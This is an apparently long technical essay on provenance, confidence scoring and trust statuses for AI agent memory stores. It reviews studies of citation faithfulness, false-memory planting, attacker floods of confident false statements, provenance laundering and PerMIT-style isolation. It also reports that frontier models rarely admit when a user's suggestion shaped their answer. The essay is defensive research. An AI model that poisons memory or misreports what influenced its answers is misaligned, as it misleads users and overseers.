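GitHub then ran A/B tests, which give a feature to some users and withhold it from others. Developers merged 90% of the changes Copilot proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without it. Feedback on its review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% positive without it. In a separate test on past code reviews, memory raised precision (the share of comments that were right) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems found) by 4%.

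Both A/B tests compared memory with no memory, so they can't show how much the citations contributed. Facts stored without citations might have produced some or all of the same gains. To find out, GitHub would have to give another group of users the same memories without the checks.

In the most relevant test, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. GitHub reports that Copilot consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it didn't publish the number of tests or failures. The bad citations also made these errors fairly easy to catch. A false memory that cites relevant code but describes it incorrectly would be a harder test.

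The documentation says that Copilot uses only validated facts. The January post, however, describes the check as an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow. A developer who copies the design could have ordinary software open the cited lines and hold back any memory whose citations no longer exist. A model would then only have to judge whether the remaining lines support the claim.

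As of late June 2026, the feature was still in public preview. It started as opt-in but had become the default for individual paying customers. In May 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* that repository administrators could stop Copilot from storing or reading facts, though this doesn't delete existing ones. When Copilot asks permission to store a memory, it now also tells the user whether other contributors will see it. If a user asks it to forget something, it directs them to where they can delete the entry and votes the entry down where voting is available.

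### When the source can't settle the question

Copilot also remembers users' personal preferences, but its check on these is much weaker because it has no file to open that would show whether a preference still applies. These memories may cite a user's own words, but GitHub says Copilot "uses its best judgment" to decide whether they are still current.

The check works for code because the cited lines are usually what the claim describes. If a memory names a log file and the code still uses that name, the memory is correct. Even for code, the check can show that three version numbers match today but not that they have to.

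Re-reading the chat of 3 March would confirm that the customer wrote "I think" about the export limit, but not what the limit is now. The January documentation page is only slightly better evidence, because the assistant can check whether the page has changed but not whether its writers have kept it up to date. The stored server response shows what the server returned on 5 March. To find the current limit, the assistant would have to send the server a new request. If the server reports the limit in each response, this uses one request from the hour's allowance.

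So a store should record where the original is and, if possible, how to repeat the observation. For the server response, it could record the request's address and settings. For the customer's remark, it could link to the same request, since the remark is about something the server can confirm.

Sometimes no check is available. Suppose another customer asks about exports on 4 March, before the assistant has the server response and while the server is down for maintenance. The assistant has the documentation page and one guess. The software can build the text for the prompt from the fields of each record, so the guess arrives as "On 3 March, a customer said they thought the export limit was 500 an hour; nobody has checked this". The assistant could then answer:

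> Our documentation gives a limit of 1,000 requests an hour, but we have an unconfirmed report that it is now 500. One call every 7.2 seconds stays within both limits.

The customer gets usable advice and the reason it might be too cautious. If the assistant had ignored the remark, it would have recommended 3.6 seconds, and the export might have failed.

Copilot's 28-day expiry also suits code better than conversation. If Copilot deletes a useful fact about a repository, it can relearn that fact from the same files. The assistant can't recover a customer's remark this way, and missing information does harm too. When Liu and Zhao removed a valid memory that a question depended on, failures rose by 92.8 to 99.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was smaller when they replaced the memory with a distorted one. A store of customer remarks might instead stop using old entries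 in answers but keep them for inspection.

### Citations that support an answer and citations that shaped it

If the assistant tells a customer on 6 March that the limit is 500 and cites the server response, the citation supports the answer. But the customer's remark was probably in the prompt too, and the model may have taken the figure from there. Wang and colleagues' distinction between support and influence therefore also applies to citations. *Citation Failure* (2025) calls attribution corroborative if it finds evidence for a statement, and contributive if it estimates which parts of the prompt affected the output.

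The customer mainly needs a citation that supports the answer. An engineer tracing a mistake also needs to know which record influenced it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store and adds the results to the prompt. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

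Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to the plot summary of an old Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

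The citation moved to the altered passage for 14% of claims on one set of questions based on Wikipedia, 14.8% on another and 9.1% on a third. On questions based on other web text, the figure was 2.9%. Three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers were no better than the model they started from. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model might cite the altered passage simply because the passage contained the words of the answer and the model had been told to answer from the passages. Either way, the citation showed only where the words appeared, not how the model found the answer.

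van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs, and measured whether it was about to add a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself mattered less than they expected. If memory assistants work in a similar way, their citations will be least reliable when several records concern the same thing. Every record about the export limit would match a question about it.

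Larger models aren't necessarily better at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions where a user had suggested an answer. When the suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. The test covered suggestions, not citations, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of what influenced its answer.

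An engineer can instead remove a record from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This test can miss a record's influence if another record contains the same information. On 6 March, the assistant would probably still answer 500 if the engineer removed only the customer's remark or only the server response, so each would appear to have had no effect. The engineer would have to remove both. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how knowledge in the weights can similarly hide a passage's effect, because the model could have answered without the passage.

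With access to a model's internal calculations, it is possible to tell some of these cases apart. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. It scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It doesn't identify which passage in the prompt a model used, though, and an answer from the intended source can still be wrong. Developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't see the internal calculations anyway. (Training a model to name sources for what is in its weights is a separate problem.)

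The easiest safeguard is to log every claim record that the software puts into each prompt. The log will include some records that the model ignored, but it won't omit any stored claim that could have affected the answer. If the server response later turns out to be wrong, an engineer can find every answer the assistant gave with that record in the prompt, including answers that cited something else.

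### Letting ordinary code choose between claims

Kwon's results suggest that a model may give little weight to the name of a source in its prompt. A developer can instead use ordinary code to compare sources and dates before the model writes its answer.

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested a simple version on a benchmark of numbered facts, where some facts contradict each other and higher numbers mark newer ones. For each question, the software retrieved ten facts. GPT-4o-mini then either answered directly or listed every fact that matched the question, without choosing between them. When it made a list, a separate step picked the newest fact. They tried both a model and ordinary code for this step.

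| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists matching facts, model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists matching facts, code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the task, and using code for the final choice added only two points on average. Some of the gain may also have come from settings, because the direct method ran with more randomness. Code is still useful because it makes the same choice every time it receives the same list, and an engineer can test the rule without calling a model.

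On LongMemEval, a test based on long chat histories, the split didn't help. It answered 26 of 45 questions correctly, against 29 for the direct method, a difference too small to mean much. One of the questions it missed was about a previous value and another required combining information over time, so a rule that always picks the newest value couldn't answer them. The software has to identify the type of question before it applies a rule.

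If the code always picked the newest claim about the export limit, a customer's guess could replace the documentation, as could happen in Graphiti. A better rule could first discard records that a person has retracted or that don't cover the date in question. It could then rank server responses above documentation and documentation above customer remarks, and use the date only to choose between sources of the same kind. If a newer claim from a weaker source contradicts the chosen claim, the code could query the server before answering.

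| Date of question | Newest claim | Source first, then date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1,000, from the documentation | 1,000, from the documentation |
| 4 March | 500, from the customer | 1,000, from the documentation; a newer remark disagrees, so check the server |
| 6 March | 500, from the server | 500, from the server |

On 4 March, the newest claim happens to match the value the server returns a day later. But choosing the newest claim would also have meant accepting 5,000 if the customer had mistyped the number. Ranking the sources catches that error and still picks up a real change, as long as the server is available. If it isn't, the code can pass both claims to the model, with the date and source written into the sentence that states each claim.

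Reddy and Challaram tested only the rule about newness, so we don't yet know how well a ranking of sources works in practice. The ranking also depends on the channel field being right, and a fixed order will sometimes be wrong, for example when the server response comes from a test machine. A developer could replace the fixed order with a numerical estimate of each source's reliability, which the system can update as it learns more.

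Code also can't determine whether two claims are about the same thing. When Reddy and Challaram examined about 30 wrong answers, roughly a quarter involved the wrong subject and another quarter a misunderstanding of the relation in the question. If the model matches a question about the standard plan to a limit for one customer's account, the code will apply its rule correctly and still choose the wrong number.

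## Setting a claim's confidence and changing it later

A system that ranks its sources in a fixed order accepts the claim from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others, even when several weaker sources disagree with it. If the system instead gives each source a numerical reliability, it can combine all the evidence into a confidence value and recalculate that value when the evidence changes.

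### Misreadings, unreliable sources and false claims

Suppose a model reads the documentation page and stores an export limit of 1,000. It may have taken the figure from the wrong row of a table. If it read the page correctly, the page may still be wrong. These risks need separate numbers:

| Question | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| Did the model read the source correctly? | The extraction run |
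| How often is this source right? | The source |
| Is the claim true? | The claim, given all the evidence about it |

An operator who has only one confidence number for a claim can't tell whether to correct the rating of the source or the prompt used to extract the claim. If the system often misreads tables when using prompt version 7, the documentation will appear unreliable, and the system will lower its confidence in every claim from those pages, including the ones it read correctly.

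*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a Google system that stored 1.6 billion statements extracted from web pages by software. The system gave each statement a probability of being true, which was at least 0.9 for 271 million of them. It combined the output of several extraction programs with what it could infer from Freebase, an existing public knowledge base.

The raw scores from the extraction programs weren't probabilities, so the researchers used a separate sample of statements with known answers to fit a curve that converted scores into probabilities. About 90% of the statements with a converted probability of 0.9 were true. A system whose probabilities match the actual frequencies is called calibrated. The researchers judged truth only by Freebase, counting a statement as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase gave only other values. They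 left out statements on which Freebase had nothing.

Knowledge Vault's probability for a statement covered both extraction mistakes and mistakes on the source website. If Knowledge Vault contained a statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, an extraction program might have confused him with his father, or the website might have been wrong. A year later, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) separated the two kinds of mistake.

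The paper's example has eight web pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The programs make so many mistakes that they extract each answer 12 times, so counting extractions gives a tie. The new model first uses the reliability of each program to infer what each page contains, and finds four pages for American and two for Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the model gives a 99.5% probability that Obama is American.

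The model also has to estimate how reliable each page is. It starts by setting every page's reliability to 80% and uses this to estimate the probability that each statement is true. It then resets each page's reliability to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps several times. The method is somewhat circular, because pages that share an error raise each other's estimated reliability. Using known answers from Freebase to set the initial reliabilities roughly halved the squared error of the model's probabilities, though Freebase also supplied many of the test answers. The support assistant could use confirmed server responses as its known answers.

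Many sources provide too few statements to judge their reliability. In Google's data, 74% of web addresses contributed fewer than five statements, so the model could pool small pages with others from the same website. Similarly, if a customer has made only one remark, the assistant could assign that customer the average reliability of all customers' remarks.

To check the results, the researchers examined 100 websites with an estimated reliability above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence in the web's network of links, so popularity is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy.

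### Combining the evidence

Odds make the calculation easy to follow. Odds of 9:1 for a limit of 1,000 over 500 mean that 1,000 is nine times as likely, which is a probability of 90% if those are the only possible limits. A source with reliability r multiplies the odds in favour of the value it supports by r/(1 − r), so a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Suppose the assistant wants to know the limit on 5 March and initially treats the two figures as equally likely. The reliabilities below are made up.

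| Evidence | Reliability | Factor | Odds, 1,000 to 500 | Confidence in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1:1 | 50% |
| Documentation page | 0.9 | 9 for 1,000 | 9:1 | 10% |
| Customer's remark | 0.6 | 1.5 for 500 | 6:1 | 14% |
| Server response | 0.95 | 19 for 500 | 6:19 | 76% |

The customer's remark barely changes the odds, while the server response reverses them. Whether 76% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

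If the customer writes back to say they were thinking of another product, the system removes their remark, the odds become 9:19, and confidence in 500 falls from 76% to 68%. The system can work this out only if it stored each piece of evidence, because a record that contains just "76%" doesn't show which factor to remove. The same applies when a source's reliability changes. If the documentation team turns out to be slow with updates and the page's reliability should be only 0.7, the system can replace that factor, and confidence in 500 rises from 76% to 92%.

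The table assumes that the model read every source correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance it took the documentation's figure from the wrong row, and that a wrong row is equally likely to give either number. The factor for the page then drops from 9 to about 6. A reviewer can remove this doubt by checking the page's exact words, without changing the estimate of the documentation's reliability.

### When copies look like confirmation

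Multiplying the factors is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the customer's remark enters the store from the chat, from a support ticket that quotes the chat, and from a weekly summary. Each entry has a different pointer, so a system that distinguishes sources only by pointer will count three sources.

| | Remark counted once | Remark counted three times |
|---|---|---|
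| Confidence in 500 before the server response | 14% | 27% |
| Confidence in 500 after it | 76% | 88% |

Six copies of one customer's guess would outweigh the documentation page. Copies also interfere with corrections. If an operator withdraws the chat message but misses the ticket and the summary, confidence in 500 falls from 88% to 83%, when it should fall to 68%.

The remedy is to use derivation links and the author field to group entries that share an origin, then count each group once. Knowledge Vault removed duplicate sources and took the square root of the number left, so 100 remaining sources counted as ten. That reduces the effect of repetition but doesn't eliminate it. Detecting which websites had copied from each other was still unsolved at the scale of *Knowledge-Based Trust*.

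A company's own store is easier to manage because the software usually knows what it copied, but the assistant's answers are harder. On 4 March, the assistant tells a customer about an unconfirmed report that the limit is 500. If that customer mentions the same limit in a new chat the next day, the chat looks like independent support, and no derivation link connects it to the original remark. The software could search its log of answers to check whether it had already given the customer that figure.

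### When updating improves the answers

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests this kind of updating in a memory system called Nous. For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a list of possible values with probabilities that add up to 100%. It updates these probabilities after each new statement using Bayes' rule, which the odds calculation also uses.

On the LoCoMo dialogues, updating didn't help. Singh compared Nous with a version that simply kept the newest value, using 385 of the questions. When a model graded the answers, the simpler version scored 72.5% and the full one 69.6%. On a stricter measure, which counts shared words, they were almost equal. Nous had few contradictions to resolve, because LoCoMo rarely contains them, and it couldn't favor more reliable statements, because in this test it gave every statement the same reliability.

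Singh then had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The new test had 60 invented scenarios in five groups, each about an attribute that people described with varying confidence. In four groups, confident wording was a good guide to the truth. In the fifth, the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident.

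| Method | Confident wording usually right | Confident wording misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Nous with reliabilities | 100% | 0% |
| A model reading all the statements | 90% | 17% |
| Keep the newest value | 67% | 42% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46% | 50% |

The 100% shows that the calculation works when the reliabilities are right, as Singh had arranged for them to be in those four groups. It doesn't measure how often confident people are right in real conversations. The lead over a model that read everything is also small, about five scenarios if the groups were equal in size.

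An attacker can easily produce the conditions of the fifth group. False statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore changed a statement's reliability to min(provenance, content), the lower of a rating for its channel and a rating for its wording, so confident wording could no longer raise a web post above the rating for web posts.

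In simulations, Singh set four trusted statements against up to 50 false ones from a channel rated 0.2. The false statements never changed the stored belief. Two other methods, keeping the newest value and relying on the wording, failed after one false statement, and majority voting failed by the time there were ten.

Singh acknowledges that the simulation assigned the channel ratings correctly from the start, while a real system would have to work them out. Singh also reports that when the false statements passed through a trusted tool, they succeeded every time unless the system traced them back to their original channel. Singh simulated that tracing but didn't build it.

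The limit also blocked true corrections. When accurate statements arrived through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most false statements.

### Why a low rating can count against a true claim

Singh describes the true corrections as underweighted, but the formula can have a stronger effect than that. Let n be the number of possible values. Nous assumes that a source with reliability r gives the true value with probability r. Otherwise it gives one of the n − 1 wrong values, each with probability (1 − r)/(n − 1). A statement that the limit is 500 therefore multiplies the odds of 500 against any other value by:

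> r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This factor equals 1 when r is 1/n, the success rate of a random guess, so the statement has no effect. When r is lower, the factor is below 1, and the statement counts as evidence against its own claim. *Knowledge-Based Trust* uses the same formula, so statements from its weakest sources would also count as evidence against their own claims.

| Possible values | No effect at | Source rated 0.2 | Source rated 0.3 |
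|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4:1 against | 2.3:1 against |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2:1 against | 1.2:1 against |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.25:1 for | 2.1:1 for |
| 11 | 0.09 | 2.5:1 for | 4.3:1 for |

When a claim has two possible values, each false statement from a channel rated 0.2 makes the true value seem more likely, so an attacker who repeats a lie 50 times strengthens the correct belief. But a true correction from a channel rated 0.3 makes the true value seem less likely, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. Singh found that the protection held for ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which fits a choice between two values.

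The protection is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the length of the list, and Nous adds each value to the list the first time it appears. An attacker might mention four invented export limits before starting to repeat a fifth. The list would then be longer than its original two values, so a source rated 0.2 would count slightly in favour of its own claims, and the attack could succeed with enough repetition.

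Counting a statement against itself makes sense if the source is wrong more often than a random guess. But someone who gives web posts a rating of 0.2 probably means that nobody knows whether to trust them. A mixture model can represent this. It assumes that a source knows the answer with probability w and otherwise picks one of the n values at random. The factor is then:

> 1 + nw / (1 − w)

When w is zero, as it could be for an anonymous web post, the factor is 1 and the statement changes nothing. The factor is never below 1, so even a weak source can't lower confidence in the claim it states. In the export example, which has two possible values, a w of 0.8 for the page, 0.2 for the remark and 0.9 for the server gives factors of 9, 1.5 and 19, the same as before.

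This model alone doesn't protect against a flood of false statements. If web posts had a w of 0.05, one post would multiply the odds by only 1.1, but 50 posts treated as independent would multiply them by about 150. The system would have to count all posts from an unverified channel as one piece of evidence. It could also query the server when such a post contradicts a stored claim, so that a true correction could still be accepted. Singh didn't test a neutral version, so we don't know how much of the lost accuracy it would recover.

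### Keeping rival claims side by side

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another memory system, BeliefMem, which doesn't have to list every possible value because the probabilities it stores don't have to add up to 100%. It is designed for situations like an agent seeing several requests to a service time out. If the agent stores "the service has failed", it may never try again and so never discover that it had only exceeded a temporary rate limit. BeliefMem stores both explanations, each with its own probability.

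Evidence in favour of a claim raises its probability by a rule known as Noisy-OR:

> new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

The rule treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the claim. If a claim has a probability of 0.7 and new evidence has a strength of 0.6, the remaining doubt shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, and the probability rises to 0.88. BeliefMem caps the probability at 0.99. A new claim starts between 0.7 and 0.9, and evidence for a competing claim resets the older claim to 0.25.

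The export limit shows how this differs from the odds calculation. The table bases the strength of the evidence on the same reliabilities as before.

| Date | Odds: 1,000 | Odds: 500 | BeliefMem: 1,000 | BeliefMem: 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | Not stored |
| 3 March | 86% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 March | 24% | 76% | 0.25 | 0.985 |

On 3 March, a single remark hedged with "I think" overrides the documentation. The remark had a strength of only 0.6, but BeliefMem raises it to 0.7, the minimum for new claims, and lowers the probability of the documentation's figure to 0.25. Copies are a problem here too, because receiving the same remark twice more would raise the probability of 500 to 0.95 without any new information.

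Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a language model supplies the strength of each piece of evidence and that the resulting numbers aren't calibrated. The numbers are useful for ranking claims, but the assistant shouldn't tell a customer that it is 98.5% sure.

The system did well at helping agents choose. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, it completed 59.9% of tasks, against 54% for the best rival. With GPT-4o-mini, its answers on LoCoMo scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct ones. Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but 41.0 in its developers' published results, so the system's advantage over Mem0 may be small.

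They also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| What the agent receives | ALFWorld tasks completed | LoCoMo word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All candidate claims, with probabilities | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidate claims, without probabilities | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely claim | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came from keeping the alternatives, and the probabilities added about eight points. On LoCoMo, the probabilities mattered more, which is hard to reconcile with Singh's finding that updating made no difference there. The version with only the most likely claim did worse than Mem0 on both tests, although Liao and colleagues describe Mem0 as storing single conclusions too. Removing the alternatives may therefore have damaged BeliefMem in other ways, so these results should be read with caution.

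Another test planted 102 false memories and followed each with both accurate and misleading observations. The correct claim overtook the false one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a store that kept a single conclusion. This is a good reason for the support assistant to keep 1,000 and 500 as separate records, even if it uses a different rule from BeliefMem's to calculate their confidence.

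### Words in place of numbers

Confidence can also be recorded as a word. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to attach one of seven grades to each claim: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One model updates the list of graded claims after each observation. Another chooses the next action based on the list, the goal and the latest observation, without access to the full history.

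The researchers trained both models together and tested them on three kinds of text adventure game, in which the player must explore rooms and find or use objects. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE won 79.3% of games, while an agent trained to act directly on the history won 74%. With an older and smaller model, Agent-BRACE won 72.8% and the best alternative won 59.5%.

The intermediate grades helped. When the researchers allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the success rate fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% with the smaller model. But the agents had been trained to use the grades, and Qwen3-4B's success rate dropped to 56.7% when only the action-choosing model received that joint training. A developer who adds the seven words to an ordinary assistant's memory shouldn't expect the same benefit.

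The grades were less convincing as probabilities. The researchers converted each word to a probability and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to about 0.28 after 14 steps, but answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The paper describes its scores as below 0.25, although the figures it reports are higher. The scores may be poor partly because the conversion gave "unknown" a probability of about zero, as if it meant "false". Another language model also decided which claims were true.

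A store can use both forms. Software can keep the numerical evidence and choose the word when it writes the claim into the prompt, so a claim with 76% confidence becomes "The export limit is probably 500 an hour". The conversion should follow a fixed rule, and "unknown" should mean there is no evidence either way. A developer would still have to check how the model responds to each word, because Kwon found that some hedges made little difference.

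### Lowering confidence with age

The odds calculation still gave the January page a reliability of 0.9 in March, although things could have changed in the meantime. Some systems lower a claim's confidence as it gets older. Nous has a formula that gradually moves every probability towards an even split. With two possible values, a confidence of 90% would drift towards 50%.

The speed of this drift affects the final result considerably. The server response arrived 54 days after the page entered the store. The table shows the final result under three assumptions about the page, with the remark and the server response unchanged.

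| Assumption | Confidence in 1,000 from the page alone | Final confidence in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The limit never changes | 90% | 76% |
| The limit changes about once every two years | 84% | 84% |
| Half the lead over 50% disappears in 54 days | 70% | 92% |

The drift should apply only to questions about the present, not to whether the limit was 1,000 on 10 January. Its rate should also depend on the kind of claim, because a customer's account manager might change but their date of birth won't.

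There is very little evidence that lowering confidence with age improves answers. The LoCoMo tests of Nous didn't use its decay formula, and Singh says the results provide no evidence for or against it. BeliefMem was tested with a related feature, which ranks old claims lower in search results but doesn't change their probability. Average success on ALFWorld was between 58.8% and 60.6% across six decay rates, and 59.8% with the feature off. One of the six rates was 1.0, which also means no decay according to the formula, yet its result on unfamiliar rooms differed by three points from the result with the feature off. Differences of a point or two between rates therefore mean very little.

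Until someone tests this properly, a developer can estimate the rates from the store. For example, if the valid times show that the company has changed its export limit twice in four years, the developer can use the table's row for one change every two years. Two changes are a small sample, but they are better evidence than a decay rate copied from another system.

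## Holding new claims on probation

The 76% confidence in a limit of 500 is probably enough for the assistant to answer a customer's question, but the company might want more certainty before the assistant changes a customer's export schedule itself. The status field therefore records what the assistant may do with a claim, separately from its confidence. A new claim normally starts on probation.

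### What each status permits

One reasonable set of permissions looks like this:

| Status | Shown to the model | Low-stakes answers | Actions | Evidence for other claims | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probationary | Yes, with the doubt in the sentence | Yes, with the doubt | No | Yes, but the new claim is also probationary | No |
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a sample check |
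| Disputed | Yes, beside the rival claim | Yes, giving both claims | No | No | No |
| Quarantined | No | No | No | No | No |
| Retracted | No | No | No | No | No |

Quarantined and retracted claims have the same permissions, but a quarantined claim is awaiting inspection and may return to use. The store keeps a retracted claim so that the software can recognise it if the same source supplies it again. A replaced claim, such as last year's limit, keeps the permissions of an accepted claim for questions about the period when it was true.

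Several recent security designs make similar distinctions. *ClawMMU* (2026) assigns web search results and the output of other software to its lowest trust level, Evidence, which the model may read but never act on. A summary gets the lowest trust level among its inputs, so a model can't raise a claim's level by rewriting it. The design in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses ordinary code to compare a memory's trust level with the risk of the action. If it is unclear which memory an action relies on, the code uses the trust level of the least trusted candidate.

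*PerMIT* (2026) is stricter. A separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted memories, and the main model receives only a reference to them. Before a tool can use the text behind a reference, a person, a checking model or both must confirm that exact text for that tool. This is safer, but the main model could hardly weigh a customer's remark against the documentation without seeing the remark.

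The store also needs rules for moving claims between statuses:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| New | Probationary | By default |
| New | Accepted | It comes from a channel that can settle the question, such as a live server response |
| Probationary | Accepted | It meets a promotion rule |
| Probationary or accepted | Disputed | A claim of similar or greater strength contradicts it |
| Accepted | Probationary | It loses the support that earned its promotion |
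| Disputed | Accepted or retracted | A check or a reviewer settles the conflict |
| Any except retracted | Quarantined | Somebody suspects tampering or a compromised source |
| Quarantined | Probationary | An inspection clears it |
| Any | Retracted | Somebody shows that it was wrong or that its source failed |

A claim that leaves quarantine goes back on probation because an inspection for tampering doesn't show that the claim is true. A retracted claim can't return, so if new evidence supports it, the software creates a new record.

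A weak claim shouldn't be able to make an accepted one disputed. Otherwise any customer could stop the assistant from acting on the documentation just by contradicting it. A weak contradiction can prompt a check instead, as it does here on 3 March:

| Date | Documentation: 1,000 | Customer: 500 | Spacing of 7.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Accepted | | |
| 3 March | Accepted, check requested | Probationary | Probationary |
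| 5 March, after the server response | Disputed as the current limit | Accepted | Accepted |

On 4 March, the assistant can suggest the 7.2-second spacing to a customer and explain the doubt about it, but it can't itself apply the spacing to the customer's schedule.

### What happened to NELL

The longest test of probation began in January 2010, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that read web pages around the clock to learn facts such as which phrases name cities and which athletes play for which teams. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the program's first 67 days.

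NELL started with 123 categories, 55 relations and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four component programs proposed candidate facts, each with a probability and a summary of the evidence. One looked for phrases such as "mayor of X", one extracted facts from lists and tables on web pages, one classified words by their form, and one inferred new facts from old ones. Another program then promoted candidates to beliefs. A candidate passed if a single component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities. It also had to be consistent with existing beliefs, so something already recorded as a city couldn't also be recorded as an emotion.

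The component that looked for phrases calculated a candidate's probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c was the number of learned phrase patterns that had found it. Three patterns gave 0.875 and four gave 0.94, so four were enough for promotion without support from any other component. This rule of thumb amounts to assuming that each pattern is wrong half the time and that the patterns' errors are independent.

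NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in 66 rounds of reading. Human judges checked a sample of 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Judged correct | Estimated wrong beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Part of the decline was unavoidable, because NELL found the easiest facts first. But its mistakes also led to more mistakes. NELL had correctly classified cookies as a baked good, and it found the phrase "cookies are enabled in" on web pages. It then learned to treat "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and used the pattern to propose "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store on a computer. The component that judged words by their form supported the proposal, because it had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" were baked goods, and NELL promoted the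 claim.

Two components had proposed the claim, as the rule required, but both had learned from the same belief about cookies. More than half of all promotions relied on evidence from more than one component, so this was a weakness in NELL's main route to promotion. The 2010 version also never demoted a belief, and once "persistent cookies" was promoted, it could serve as an example for learning more patterns.

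Error rates varied widely by subject. Every sampled belief about record labels was correct throughout the run. For card games, the share of correct beliefs fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while the number promoted rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Casino spam was the main cause. An operator who checked only the overall average would have missed the complete failure in card games.

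*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) covers NELL's first seven and a half years. By July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, of which 3.81 million, or about 3%, had high confidence under much the same rule as before. NELL could now delete beliefs whose confidence had dropped. People had also marked beliefs as wrong 85,088 times in its first 802 rounds.

NELL's reading also improved. Mitchell and colleagues retrained it on 12 snapshots of its store from between 2010 and 2016, and the versions trained on later snapshots made more accurate predictions in a sample of 31 categories and relations. That test measured new predictions, so it doesn't show whether the share of correct beliefs in the store recovered from its 2010 average of 74%.

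NELL still made self-reinforcing errors. It assigned high confidence to the claim that phrases ending in "layer" were positions in sports teams, and so accepted "cloud layer" as one. It could not easily discover the mistake, because the new examples agreed with its existing beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that such a program can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but not whether they are correct.

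NELL stored the reasons for its beliefs, but its promotion rule counted supporting components regardless of what they had learned from. A store with derivation links can check for shared origins among components, as it should among copied remarks.

### Separating storage from permission to assert

In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) let an assistant use a claim in an answer only if it passes the check on origins. They focus on what an assistant says about itself, its user and their past dealings. In their example, an assistant reads a document that falsely presents the user as happy to share data publicly. Consolidation adds this claim to the user's profile, and in a later session the assistant tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

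Their design lets the store keep such material but gives each item a role and limits which roles it can take later. An observed event or a message from an identified person counts as grounded, while a model's guess or an unchecked web page doesn't. A guess can become a hypothesis, but nothing that depends on the guess can ever become an observation or a report of what someone said. Promoting an item creates a new record with links to its evidence and leaves the old record unchanged.

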